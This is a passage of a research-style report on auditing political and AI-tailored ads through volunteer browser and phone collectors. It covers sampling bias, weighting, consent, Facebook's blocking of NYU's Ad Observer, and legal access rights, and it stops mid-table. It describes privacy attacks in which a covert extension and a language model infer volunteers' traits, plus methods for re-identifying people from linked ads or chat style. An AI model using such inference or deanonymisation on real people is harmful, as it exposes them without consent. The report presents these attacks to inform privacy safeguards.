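Who Targets Me identifies political ads by checking each ad against its lists of political advertisers in more than 50 countries, rather than by scoring words as ProPublica did. If Ellen Marsh is on the list, every version of her ad counts as political, whatever its wording. But a front group with a new page will not be on the list, so a careful collector would use both methods.

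Who Targets Me also invites volunteers to give their age, gender, approximate location and place on the left–right spectrum, and uses an anonymous key to link each person's ads. ProPublica deliberately did not link each person's ads, except in its 2018 panel.

The Australian Ad Observatory, a university project launched in October 2021, shows the value of linking ads to the volunteers who saw them. Its volunteers filled in a questionnaire, and the plugin stored their answers with their ads. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,514 exposures to ads from the conservation charity WWF Australia during 2022, and 1,069 to ads from the clothing brand Snag Tights. WWF's ads reached 423 volunteers and Snag's only 98, so the average viewer saw WWF's ads about six times and Snag's about eleven times. ProPublica's impressions field would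 have shown the total exposures but not how often each viewer saw the ads.

Linking ads to individual volunteers puts the volunteers' privacy at risk. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) used the Australian data to show that a language model can infer traits such as gender and party preference from a person's ads, often better than chance.

The National Internet Observatory, based at Northeastern University in Boston, links far more than ads to each participant. Its extension can record the sites that participants visit and copy selected pages, and its phone apps record which apps they use. Its search data include the ads that appear among Google and Bing results. The Observatory's *FAQ* explains that each participant has a unique number so that the project can study how people's behaviour varies. The Observatory reports that about 10,000 people have taken part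 since November 2022 and that between 2,000 and 3,000 are active.

Linked panels are older than ProPublica's extension. In the six weeks before the 2016 US election, Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin–Madison used a browser extension to collect ads received by more than 10,000 voters (UW–Madison, *One person, one algorithm, one vote*). *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) combined ads captured from members of a commercial survey panel with their survey answers and official turnout records. An anonymous archive could not support such a study because it does not link ads to the people who received them, so researchers cannot check whether those people voted. The "likely" in the title is appropriate because the ads were not assigned at random.

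| Collector | How people joined | What links ads to a person | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Ad Collector, from 2017 | Open call by newsrooms | Nothing, outside the 2018 panel | Computers |
| Who Targets Me, from 2017 | Open call | Anonymous key and optional profile | Computers |
| Brazilian monitor, 2018 | Friends and family, then press coverage | Activity by user, without a questionnaire | Computers |
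| Australian Ad Observatory, from 2021 | Open call, mostly through public broadcasting | Questionnaire answers without names | Computers at first, later Android phones |
| National Internet Observatory, from 2022 | Mostly paid recruitment | Permanent number and repeated surveys | Computers, Android phones and iPhones |

### Why phones matter and how to capture their ads

ProPublica's developers said their extension could not collect ads shown on phones, ads that play before or during a video, or ads that ran only on Instagram. They pointed out that many ads run with the same content on both Facebook and Instagram, so an archive collected on computers still includes some of the ads that phone users see.

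Who Targets Me has chosen to collect ads only from computers. It considers phone monitoring too intrusive or too much work for volunteers, and calls desktop use "a good proxy". It offers no measurements to support this claim, which is weakest for young people because they rely more on their phones for news and social media. If a campaign made an AI-generated video for 20-year-olds and ran it only in the TikTok app, none of the desktop collectors in the table would record it.

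A browser extension cannot record what happens in a phone's other apps, so some collectors record the screen. The Australian researchers built one for Android called MOAT. According to its privacy policy, ADM+S's *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*, the app checks whether Facebook, Instagram or TikTok is open by using Android's accessibility service, which lets one app detect what another is displaying. If none of them is open, MOAT discards the recording. Otherwise it uses image analysis to pick out the ads and saves them to an album. Volunteers can delete any of the ads before sending the rest. The policy covers a study of alcohol advertising in which participants received $100 for two weeks of collection and an interview.

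For the 2025 Australian federal election, the team recruited people in key electorates and collected more than 22,000 ads, according to QUT (2026), the university that led the work. Bruns (2025) reports in *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising*, based on a talk by the team's leader, that the project had just over 100 paid participants and that political ads made up 5% of the ads on Facebook, 2% on Instagram and almost none on TikTok. Even if the Facebook rate had applied on every platform, the total would have been about 1,100 political ads. That may be enough to find an undeclared sponsor, but spread over many campaigns, it leaves very few ads for comparing the versions that different groups received.

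Collecting ads on phones misses some people and some ads. MOAT excludes iPhone owners, as did ADM+S's *Research seeking young Australians to take part in a digital advertising study* (2025), a call for participants aged 16 to 24. Phones also shut down background apps to save battery, which can stop the collector. *Crepe* (2024) describes a tool that researchers set up by demonstrating which part of the screen to copy. The tool recorded 358 Instagram Story ads from three people over three days each, or about 40 per person per day, with occasional interruptions. Researchers can't tell an interruption from a period without ads unless the collector also logs when it was running.

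### Who volunteers

Some volunteers install a collector but never contribute data. More than 2,000 people installed the Brazilian extension, but only 715 actively used it. In Australia, about a third of 2,012 volunteers never contributed an ad, apparently because Facebook gave them a version of its page that the plugin could not read. Among those who did contribute, 1,052 people gave 1,000 ads or fewer, while one gave 25,788, about 3.5% of the year's exposures. An auditor can limit the influence of such heavy users by calculating a figure for each volunteer and then averaging those figures.

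Volunteers also tend to resemble the audience of whoever recruited them. Many of the Australian volunteers seem to have come from the website of the ABC, the national public broadcaster, whose digital news audience is older, more educated and further to the left than Australians overall. The volunteers were skewed in the same ways. Compared with Australian Facebook users, they included too few women under 45 and too many men over 55.

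ProPublica tried to reach people who were not its readers. On the installation page, it wrote that monitoring political ads was not "a partisan issue" and asked volunteers to share the tool with friends and family on Facebook. Sharing could bring in people outside ProPublica's audience, though friends and relatives often have similar politics. Chrome's warning that the extension could "read and change your data" on Facebook probably also put off people who had no particular reason to trust ProPublica.

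Tom Cardoso, who ran the project at the Globe and Mail, expected that promoting it on the paper's site and Twitter would not attract a diverse enough group of volunteers. "If we get one person in Yukon, it's not enough," he said in Nieman Lab's *ProPublica's Facebook-monitoring political ad tool (which Facebook fought) is alive again* (2019). He hoped other Canadian media would promote the tool, and considered buying Facebook ads to recruit people the paper did not reach.

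Paying people changes the imbalance without removing it. The National Internet Observatory recruits through online ads, and its enrolment page, *Join Today!*, offers $10 for using one of its phone apps for 30 days. Quintana Mathé's 2024 slides, *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, compare the active participants with national figures. People aged 65 and over made up 7% of the panel and 22% of the population, while people with no education beyond high school made up 17% of the panel and 38% of the population. The panel was too young, whereas the Australian one had too many older men, but it also leaned left, with 13% calling themselves extremely liberal, compared with 5% in a national election survey. Many participants were professional survey takers.

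The panel also lost about 21% of its participants each month. At that rate, 24% (0.79^6) of the people who joined six months before an election would still be in it on polling day. If the people who leave differ from those who stay, changes in the recorded ads over the campaign may partly result from changes in who is recording them.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

An auditor who knows the volunteers' traits can give more weight to the groups that are too small:

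weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the panel

For people aged 65 and over in the American panel, the weight is 22 / 7, or about 3.1. For everyone else it is 78 / 93, or 0.84. Suppose an ad about Medicare reached 10% of the older participants and 2% of the rest. The unweighted estimate of its reach is 2.6%, and the weighted estimate is 3.8%. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because each older participant counts about three times. A thousand weighted participants give an estimate about as precise as 740 participants from a panel that needed no weights.

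The calculation assumes that the 70-year-olds in the panel received the same ads as other 70-year-olds. Pollsters make a similar assumption about opinions, but it is riskier for ads because platforms choose them partly by what people read and click, and those habits also influence who answers a newsroom's appeal. Two retired women in the same town may get quite different ads if only one follows investigative journalism, but weights for age, gender and region would not distinguish between them. Adding education and politics to the weights helps, but no questionnaire covers everything a platform uses to choose ads.

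Weighting can't recover an ad that no volunteer recorded. If an ad targets ProPublica's hypothetical 1,300 female motorcyclists in Nashville, and one Facebook user in 10,000 runs the collector, the chance that at least one volunteer records the ad is 1 − 0.9999^1300, or about 12%, even if all 1,300 see it on a computer. If one in 200 of the motorcyclists ran the collector, the chance would be above 99%.

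Recruiting heavily in a few groups that campaigns are likely to target is therefore often better than enlarging a general panel. ADM+S's project page, *Australian Ad Observatory*, includes a plan to recruit undecided voters in marginal electorates. The auditor still has to guess the groups in advance, and should not use a panel chosen this way to estimate what the whole country saw.

### What a collector of AI-tailored ads has to add

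ProPublica's dataset has a list of ad explanations for each ad but only one field for its text. This works if everyone sees the same words, but if a platform assembles several wordings under one ad number, the record has no obvious place for the others. A collector of AI-tailored ads should store a separate row for every exposure, with the exact text and image or video that appeared, and use the ad number only for grouping. It has to store these rows before a classifier or duplicate filter discards anything.

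Each row also needs the time the volunteer saw the ad. Suppose volunteers over 50 recorded "Your emergency room is closing" while younger ones recorded "Our county will lose 400 jobs". If the older volunteers' copies all come from the first week of October and the younger ones' from the second, Ellen Marsh may have changed her message for everyone. Copies from the same days would be much better evidence that the groups were getting different versions.

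Finally, each row needs a pseudonym that stays the same for as long as the volunteer takes part, linked to a short profile. The four details that Who Targets Me requests would be a reasonable start for the profile. A stable pseudonym lets the auditor tell ten viewers from one viewer who saw an ad ten times, and check whether someone who ignores one version soon receives another, without collecting names. The collector should also date the profile answers, because a volunteer who moves away in September should not count as one of the hospital's neighbours in October.

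## Consent and the privacy of volunteers and bystanders

An archive that links every ad to a pseudonym, a short profile and an exact time can show whether different people get different messages, but it is also a detailed record of what each person saw. Before volunteers can consent, they need to know what the collection tool copies from their screens, what its operators publish, who might work out which records are theirs, and how to withdraw.

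### What the browser's warning leaves out

Chrome warned that ProPublica's extension could "read and change your data" on all Facebook sites. Firefox's permissions for Ad Observer, listed on the add-on page of NYU's Cybersecurity for Democracy project, cover the user's data on Facebook and YouTube. Such extensions could therefore read private messages and friends' posts on Facebook, because the browsers offer no permission limited to ads. ProPublica promised to copy only the ads and basic details about their audience and timing. Volunteers have to rely on that kind of promise, so the consent screen has to state exactly what will be collected.

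Under NYU's privacy policy for Ad Observer, users consent by installing the extension and withdraw by uninstalling it. People who install the National Internet Observatory's extension must go through a separate consent process before they can take part. The separate process is safer, because clicking an "Add" button is poor evidence that someone has read about publication or re-identification.

Withdrawing may remove less data than volunteers expect. Uninstalling Ad Observer stops the collection, but NYU keeps the ads it already has because it has anonymised them. Researchers can't delete a volunteer's records if they can't identify which ones are hers. Stable pseudonyms make deletion possible, so they give her more control afterwards, but they also expose her more. With either design, researchers can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and they should explain this in the consent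 form.

Ad Observer's users can choose to give their age group, gender and ethnicity. The extension then sends NYU an ID number with each ad, and NYU adds these details to its public database but leaves out the ID. Someone reading the database can see that a woman in a certain age group received a hospital ad, but not which other ads she received.

The Australian Ad Observatory asks for much more, including postcode, income, education, employment and party preference. On its sign-up form, it describes these details as "de-identified". Its data has two brackets for gender, seven for age, twelve for income, four for education, and five each for employment and party. Together these allow 16,800 combinations, so in a postcode with 10,000 residents, many people would have a combination that no one else shared. If the file leaked, a neighbour or employer who knew those facts about a volunteer could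 identify her record without her name.

### Facebook's objection to Ad Observer

Facebook cited privacy when it suspended the NYU researchers' accounts in August 2021. Writing for the company in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Mike Clark (2021) said the extension had collected usernames, links to user profiles and ad explanations, some of which were not public. He added that it had collected data about users who had neither installed it nor consented. If those users were volunteers' friends, the charge would be serious, because volunteers cannot consent on their friends' behalf.

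Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reviewed an earlier version of the Ad Observer extension in September 2018 and reviewed the extension again in October 2020, according to its *Documentation of Privacy Review for AdObserver*. Each review covered the code and the consent screens, and the developers changed their code in response each time. In *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, Mozilla reported that the extension collected ads and their targeting information but no personal posts and nothing about friends. It also found that the sharing of demographic details was off by default and that users could look through what the extension had collected.

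Mozilla was not neutral, since it had encouraged people to install Ad Observer and had accused Facebook of disabling one of Mozilla's own tools in 2019. But the code is public, so a critic could have pointed to any lines that copied friends' data. Still, a code review covers only the version that the reviewers read, and it can't establish what the operators do with the data once they have it.

The people who had not consented appear to have been advertisers. Laura Edelson, who led the NYU project, said in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) that, to her knowledge, Facebook was treating the names of advertisers' pages as private user data. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* cites the Protocol reporter Issie Lapowsky on the same point. Facebook allows only public pages to advertise, and Ad Observer's description of what it collects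 lists the advertiser's name first. An archive of political ads would be nearly useless without the sponsors' names, and someone who pays to show strangers a political message has a weak claim to anonymity.

Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency's Samuel Levine replied in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021) that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research.

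Part of the objection is valid. Some advertisers are private individuals, such as a therapist promoting her practice under her own name, and a collector that keeps commercial ads will store their names too. An ad can also show the names of friends who have liked it, and the privacy of those friends depended on ProPublica updating the code that removed their names whenever Facebook's pages changed. A careless or malicious extension also requests the same browser permission as a careful one. *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics*, published in the newsletter Stratechery, concluded that Facebook had "the core issue correct" but had handled it almost completely wrong. The risk Facebook described is a good reason to require outside review of every collector, but Ad Observer had passed such a review.

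### What ads reveal about the people who see them

Facebook's complaint concerned people who had not installed the extension. The volunteers may face a greater privacy risk, as Chen and colleagues showed with the Australian data. They imagined an attacker who runs a harmless-looking extension, such as an ad blocker or coupon finder, that already has permission to read web pages. The extension secretly copies the ads each user sees, and the attacker uses an off-the-shelf language model to infer what kind of person would have received them. The attacker needs no access to Facebook's databases and no training in machine learning. Anyone who obtained a volunteer archive in which each person's ads were linked could do the same.

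Chen and colleagues began with more than 700,000 ad observations from 2021 to 2023. They split each person's ads into sessions, starting a new one after any gap longer than 389 seconds, and kept sessions of 3 to 50 ads from people with at least three sessions. That left 435,314 exposures in 63,864 sessions from 891 people.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, partly for its low cost, to turn each ad into a caption, a set of categories and a list of the brands and places in it. From these descriptions, the model guessed six traits for each session and summarised its reasons. It then guessed the traits again from all of a person's summaries. The researchers compared these final guesses with the volunteers' questionnaire answers and with random guesses weighted by national figures. The last column below gives a tougher comparison. It shows the score for giving everyone the most common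 answer, calculated from the make-up of the sample.

| Trait (number of options) | Language model correct | Random draw from national figures | Commonest answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 74.9% | 49.9% | 63.5% |
| Age (7) | 41.2% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Employment (3) | 62.0% | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| Education (3) | 44.9% | 26.6% | 42.0% |
| Party preference (5) | 39.9% | 19.9% | 37.1% |
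| Income (12) | 9.1% | 8.3% | 16.5% |

The ads clearly revealed gender and age. The model's wrong guesses about age were usually close, and its average error was less than one bracket. The result for party looks impressive against the national figures partly because the volunteers were so unusual. Only 3% of them preferred the conservative Liberal–National coalition, and guessing "Labor" for everyone would have done almost as well as the model. But that guess would never identify a Green voter, and it would get about 11% on macro F1, a score that gives each party equal weight, against the model's 24%. So the ads contain some information about politics, but too little to predict any one person's party reliably. For income, the model did worse than guessing the same answer for everyone, though its wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones.

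Stronger models can infer more about a volunteer from the same ads. On 100 sampled sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified gender correctly 60% of the time, six human annotators averaged 74%, and GPT-5 reached 76%. Volunteers who agree to publication therefore also accept the risk that future models will infer more from their ads than current ones can.

A list of ads can also identify the person who received them, although Chen and colleagues inferred traits and did not try to name anyone. Suppose someone obtains the linked ads of 2,000 unnamed volunteers and knows that a colleague is among them. The colleague has posted screenshots of three ads she saw, each of which reached 2% of the volunteers. If the three audiences are independent, the expected number of other volunteers who saw all three is 2,000 × 0.02³, or 0.016. Her list is therefore almost certainly the only match, and it shows every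 other ad she received, perhaps for debt advice or a fertility clinic. Real audiences overlap more than independent ones would, so identifying her might take five or six ads instead of three.

Removing names does not prevent this. NYU's claim that its data are "fully and irreversibly anonymised" is plausible for single ads published without an ID, but would not be for a stream of ads linked by an ID.

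### Donated conversations and the people in them

Chat histories are even more revealing, and people seem to know it. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. But auditing persuasion inside chatbots requires these conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe how they obtained a large set.

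The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to get their records from OpenAI and uploaded them to the researchers' website. The dataset, InVivoGPT, holds 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

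The researchers told participants about the risks and obtained their explicit consent. Participants had to donate their conversations, for which they received $5. They could also donate uploaded and generated files for another $3, and shared conversations and ratings of ChatGPT's replies for $1 each. The researchers did not collect the file containing the user's name, phone number and email address. They keep the data on secure servers, do not share them with third parties and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. They used GPT-4o to label the conversations, reasoning that OpenAI had already received everything in them, and chose a version of the service that does not use customers' data to improve its models.

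Leaving out the profile file removed little of the personal information. GPT-4o found personal data in 35% of conversations, and in more than half of those about mental health. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o's labels were right 79% of the time in a hand-checked sample. Details about family and friends were the second most common type of personal data, just behind locations. A participant who asks how to help her sister through a divorce can consent to sharing information about herself, but her sister hasn't consented and probably doesn't know that the conversation exists.

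Chatbots are taking in more of this bystander data, meaning information about people who never consented. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate a particular person, describes a plugin that OpenAI released in August 2026 to let ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages. The other person in each exchange gets no notice and can't opt out. If the user later donates her chat history, her friends' messages may be in it. The researchers replaced third parties' names in their own system, but they warn that this can limit how well it recalls useful information. An auditor who removes bystanders' details faces the same loss, and could miss a case where a chatbot uses a sister's illness to sell insurance.

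The donation project behind *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses software to replace names with generic markers as soon as a ChatGPT archive arrives. But Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found that chat histories can still reveal personal traits after such cleaning. They removed messages in which users stated their own traits from histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An open language model still inferred country with a weighted F1 score of 0.86 out of 1, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. Weighted F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

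The errors followed stereotypes. The model classified half of the women as men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Inferring volunteers' traits from their chats instead of using the questionnaire would invade their privacy and still put many of them in the wrong group.

Writing style can link a person's conversations even when they state no personal traits. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), an attacker matched at least one conversation to its author for about 10% of users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and for 50–75% in another dataset, SWE-Chat. The attacker tolerated a false match rate of 10%, which is high for accusing anyone but low enough to draw up a list of suspects. Tools that rewrite the text to disguise its style made almost no difference. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen,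 Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent with internet access to find the real identities of participants in a set of research interviews by Anthropic, starting from the conversations alone.

An archive should also delete the original conversation links and ID numbers. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found that 15 of 20 popular chatbots pass these to outside advertising, analytics or social media companies. If a published transcript kept its original ID number, one of these companies might be able to match the transcript to a person it already tracks.

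### Withholding persuasion transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, does not allow its researchers to share transcripts of persuasion experiments with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues give two reasons in their 2026 study of AI and expert persuaders: the conversations often contain personal data, and a developer could use them to train more persuasive models, because each comes with a measurement of how far it changed the person's mind. The researchers published 24 example transcripts and measures computed from the rest, such as the number of claims.

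Thorough redaction could in principle deal with the first reason but not the second, because a transcript without names is just as useful for training. The second reason applies less to a volunteer archive, which usually has no measure of whether anyone changed their mind. It would apply if the auditor asked volunteers to rate their opinions before and after a chat, or recorded which sales pitches led to a purchase.

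*Talk2AI* (2026) published the persuasive conversations of 770 people online, in the original Italian and six machine translations. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken persuasion, released 19 sample transcripts with only the AI's side. Leaving out the person's side removes most of what the person disclosed, although the AI may have repeated some of it. Readers can still check the AI's claims, but they can't tell whether it adapted to the person, because they can't see the remarks it was answering.

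### What each safeguard costs the audit

An audit of personalisation has to link the ads each volunteer saw to that volunteer's profile. The auditor can still follow data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more than the purpose requires, by asking for an age bracket instead of a birth date and a region instead of a postcode. An audit of ads about something as local as a hospital closure may need the postcode. The auditor can also limit where the linked records go.

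One option is to analyse the material on the volunteer's own device and send only the results. Her computer could report that she saw the second version of the hospital ad and that it made two claims, then discard the page. For chats, it could extract the labelled ads and leave the rest of the conversation, including the details of her sister's divorce, on the device. This protects privacy strongly, but the auditor can find only what the software is already built to detect. Nobody can reanalyse the material later with a better classifier, and the auditor would never receive an unlabelled sales pitch woven into the chatbot's answer.

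Aggregation means publishing counts for groups and nothing about individuals. A common precaution is to leave out any group below a minimum size, such as ten people. But this would exclude an ad aimed at a few hundred people if only four volunteers saw it, and ads with small audiences are the reason for collecting from volunteers. Counts can also reveal what an individual saw. If the archive reports that 11 women over 50 saw an ad, then reports 10 after one volunteer withdraws, anyone who knows who withdrew can tell that she saw it. Adding a small random number to each count obscures such changes, but it also obscures real differences between small groups.

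Delaying publication does little harm if it applies only to the linked records. The auditor can publish the ads at once, without information about viewers, and hold back the linked records until after the election, which gives volunteers time to look through their records and withdraw. Holding back the ads too would be a mistake, because a warning about an ad with the wrong polling date is useless after polling day. The records are just as revealing after a delay, though, and blurring the times may not help much. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of the ads, the model's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.4% for gender and did not change for party.

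A secure research room keeps the full records in a controlled system, where approved people can analyse them but take out only results. The study *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) handled paid donations of ChatGPT and Gemini histories in roughly this way, restricting access to authorised team members and reporting only totals. Of the four safeguards, this one preserves the most information for an audit of personalisation, because every exposure stays linked. However, outsiders can't rerun the analysis unless someone gives them access.

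It matters a great deal who controls the platform on which researchers study ads. Facebook offered the NYU researchers access to its own platform, which had targeting data on ads from the 2020 election, but they declined. Clark called that data more comprehensive than what they had collected. Even if he was right, researchers who use such a platform depend on the audited company for both the records and permission to use them, and can't discover ads that the company left out.

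A volunteer archive can avoid this dependence by running its own room and admitting at least one independent team to check its results. It still needs a deletion date, since locked servers do not protect records from a court order or a later breach. Karnam and colleagues' three-year limit protects their participants from what future models could infer from the conversations, but once the conversations are deleted, nobody can recheck the findings against them.

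## Keeping access: platform blocks, account bans and legal rights

An archive depends on the platform for new records, however securely it stores the ones it has. Between 2018 and 2021, Facebook changed its page code in ways that broke ad-collection tools, and it also sent researchers a legal demand and closed their accounts.

### How Facebook broke the collector

ProPublica's extension found ads on Facebook by looking for the word "Sponsored". In 2018, as ProPublica documented, Facebook added invisible letters to the code behind that word, so the extension read "SpSonSsoSredS" while volunteers still saw "Sponsored". Later Facebook also put an invisible "Sponsored" on posts from volunteers' friends, which the extension then mistook for ads. Many volunteers noticed, because menus opened unexpectedly or the page kept scrolling back to the top. ProPublica thought Facebook had probably aimed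 some of these changes at ad blockers as well.

The extension kept working through all this, but in January 2019 Facebook blocked it from reading the ad explanation, which the software opened with automated clicks. Browsers mark clicks as "isTrusted" only if they come from a person's mouse. Facebook added code that ignored unmarked clicks only on the "Why am I seeing this?" button, so software could still like a page, play a video or click on an ad. As Nieman Lab reported, the extension could still collect the ads themselves. The change also disabled similar tools from Mozilla and Who Targets Me.

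Facebook had warned ProPublica in August 2018, when its product director Rob Leathern said that the project "serves an important purpose" but that Facebook would start enforcing its terms of service. After the block, a spokesperson called the change a "routine update" against ad blockers and scrapers, which could expose people's information to "bad actors". Facebook also said that the same menu lets users hide or report an ad. These are reasonable grounds for limiting automated clicks, but they apply at least as well to the like button, which bots were already abusing. Facebook answered that it had other ways of stopping bots there.

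The new code also sent Facebook a record each time it detected an ad transparency tool. Facebook said it wanted to know what share of the requests for explanations came from plugins. Consent forms should therefore warn volunteers that the platform may be able to tell who is running the collector.

### Telling a block from a fall in advertising

Suppose a panel normally records 20 ads per active volunteer per day, including one political ad, and obtains the ad explanation for 18 of the 20. The table shows what it would record after each of Facebook's changes, and after a real fall in political advertising. The row on friends' posts assumes that the extension wrongly copies 40 of these posts per person, none about politics.

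| What happened | Items recorded per person per day | Political share | Share with an ad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 20 | 5% | 90% |
| Invisible letters inside "Sponsored" | 0 | Nothing to measure | Nothing to measure |
| False "Sponsored" on friends' posts | 60 | 1.7% | 30% |
| Software clicks rejected | 20 | 5% | 0% |
| Campaign ends and commercial ads fill the space | 20 | 0% | 90% |

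An archive that stores only political ads would be empty both when the campaign ended and when Facebook hid the word "Sponsored". To tell these apart, the collector has to count every ad, even those it does not keep. The false marks could also mislead an auditor who looks only at percentages, since the political share falls by two-thirds while each volunteer still sees one political ad a day. In practice, some friends' posts would be about politics, and the classifier might let them into the archive as ads. An "ad" with no named payer and no explanation may be one of these posts.

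The click block is the easiest to detect. If 90% of ads normally come with an explanation, the chance that five in a row lack one is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, provided the failures are independent. Five failures from one volunteer with a faulty installation would not be independent, so an alarm should require missing explanations from several people.

A platform may also introduce a change that blocks ad collection for some users before others. The panel's average would then fall gradually, much as it would if advertisers were cutting back. The auditor can distinguish the two by checking each volunteer's figures. A partial block reduces some volunteers' figures to zero and leaves others unchanged, while a real decline usually causes smaller falls across many volunteers.

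A check by eye can settle doubtful cases. A member of staff scrolls through Facebook with the collector running and counts the ads:

capture rate = ads recorded / ads counted by eye

Suppose the archive's daily total falls from 1,000 ads to 400, while the capture rate falls from 95% to 38%. Dividing each total by its capture rate gives about 1,050 ads on both days, so the drop comes from a failure in the collector, not a change in advertising. One employee's feed is a small sample, so several people should repeat the check on different accounts.

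### The NYU dispute

Facebook's conflict with New York University began in the summer of 2020. According to Facebook's Clark, the company warned the researchers that summer that their tool would break its terms of service. Clark said the warning came before the tool's launch, but the extension had already come out in March. Laura Edelson told The Markup that in a conversation that summer, Facebook said it did not like the project.

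In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a formal letter telling them to stop. Facebook also demanded that they delete everything they had collected, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It gave them 45 days, until 30 November, which Clark described as "long after Election Day". The researchers kept collecting data, and the two sides were still negotiating in the days before Facebook acted.

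Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts on the evening of 3 August 2021, along with the project's apps, pages and other access to the platform, according to the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *NYU Ad Observatory*. Facebook cited a Federal Trade Commission order as justification. Within days, the agency's Samuel Levine rejected that justification and said he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Facebook then admitted that the order had not forced it to disable the accounts, EFF reported. Its remaining grounds were its own terms and privacy, and Mozilla's review of the extension had largely answered the privacy objection.

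The extension, which had about 16,000 users, kept working, but the researchers lost access to Facebook's ad library and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for following public posts. Facebook had no professional accounts for researchers, so the team had used personal ones. Edelson told The Markup that she had been left with nowhere to post personal pictures.

The library had supplied most of the data for the Ad Observatory, NYU's public website on political advertising, because the volunteers saw only a small fraction of all ads. The website shut down, as did a private tool that civil society groups used to monitor misinformation and hate speech. Other researchers also lost library data that NYU had been passing on to them with Facebook's permission.

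Edelson argued that a company worried about the extension would have sued, blocked it or asked the browser stores to remove it. She thought Facebook had singled out her team because, unlike similar projects, they published data on targeting. Her first point is strong evidence that the bans did little for privacy, but it does not show why Facebook imposed them. Facebook may have chosen the sanction it could impose most quickly without going to court.

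### Contract and computer-access claims in the United States

A platform can bring two main kinds of claim against a collector. It can sue for breach of contract, because people accept its terms when they open an account and those terms usually forbid automated copying. It can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law with criminal penalties. According to EFF, Facebook had a history of treating a breach of its terms as a breach of this law.

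The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even for a forbidden purpose. That reasoning helps a volunteer, who is entitled to open her own Facebook feed. But the Court left open whether contract terms alone can put part of a computer system off limits.

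A later case is closer to volunteer collection. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that shops on Amazon for customers. A trial court had temporarily barred the agent from the site, but the federal appeals court for the western states lifted that order on 4 August 2026. The court explained that when a customer gives the agent a task, it is the customer who "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, had cited *Van Buren* in a brief in the case.

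An ad collector also runs in the volunteer's browser, under her login and at her request, so its developers could make the same argument. They shouldn't rely on it too heavily. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its computer-access claims, and sent the case back for further proceedings. Courts in other regions can disagree. The argument also implies that the volunteer accessed the site, and a platform that objects can close her account.

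Contract claims are harder to rule out, although the National Law Review's *X Corp Loses Battle Over Public Data Access* describes three that failed in California in 2024. Meta and X each lost to Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, and X also lost to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had used scraped posts to criticise X. In X's case against Bright Data, Judge William Alsup objected that X was trying to give itself something like copyright over its users' posts. He also doubted that X cared about privacy, since it would let others copy posts "so long as it gets paid", Courthouse News reported.

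These rulings are only partly reassuring, because they concerned public posts and the Meta ruling depended on the copying being done by visitors who were not logged in. A volunteer is logged in, and some of what her extension copies is visible only to her. The suit against the non-profit is also still pending. X says the research cost it millions of dollars, and the appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 but has not yet ruled, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University.

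In August 2018, the month Leathern warned ProPublica, the institute had asked Facebook to create a safe harbour, a promise in its terms not to act against journalists and researchers who followed set safeguards. The institute wrote that it knew of no case in which Facebook had sued any journalist or researcher over its terms. But Facebook had told several to stop, and some had weakened or abandoned their investigations for fear of being sued. Facebook was still resisting the proposal in January 2019.

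Someone has to decide who counts as a researcher. Jameel Jaffer, the institute's director, preferred to let Facebook decide rather than accept a ban on everyone, but an audited company would then choose its own auditors. A law could take that choice away from the company, and EFF wanted legislators to exempt tools like Ad Observer from anti-hacking law. Even a generous exemption would not stop a platform from breaking these tools by adding invisible letters to its page. Researchers would also need a right to the data, which the EU has begun to provide.

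### What Article 40 offers in the European Union

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to access these services' data.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
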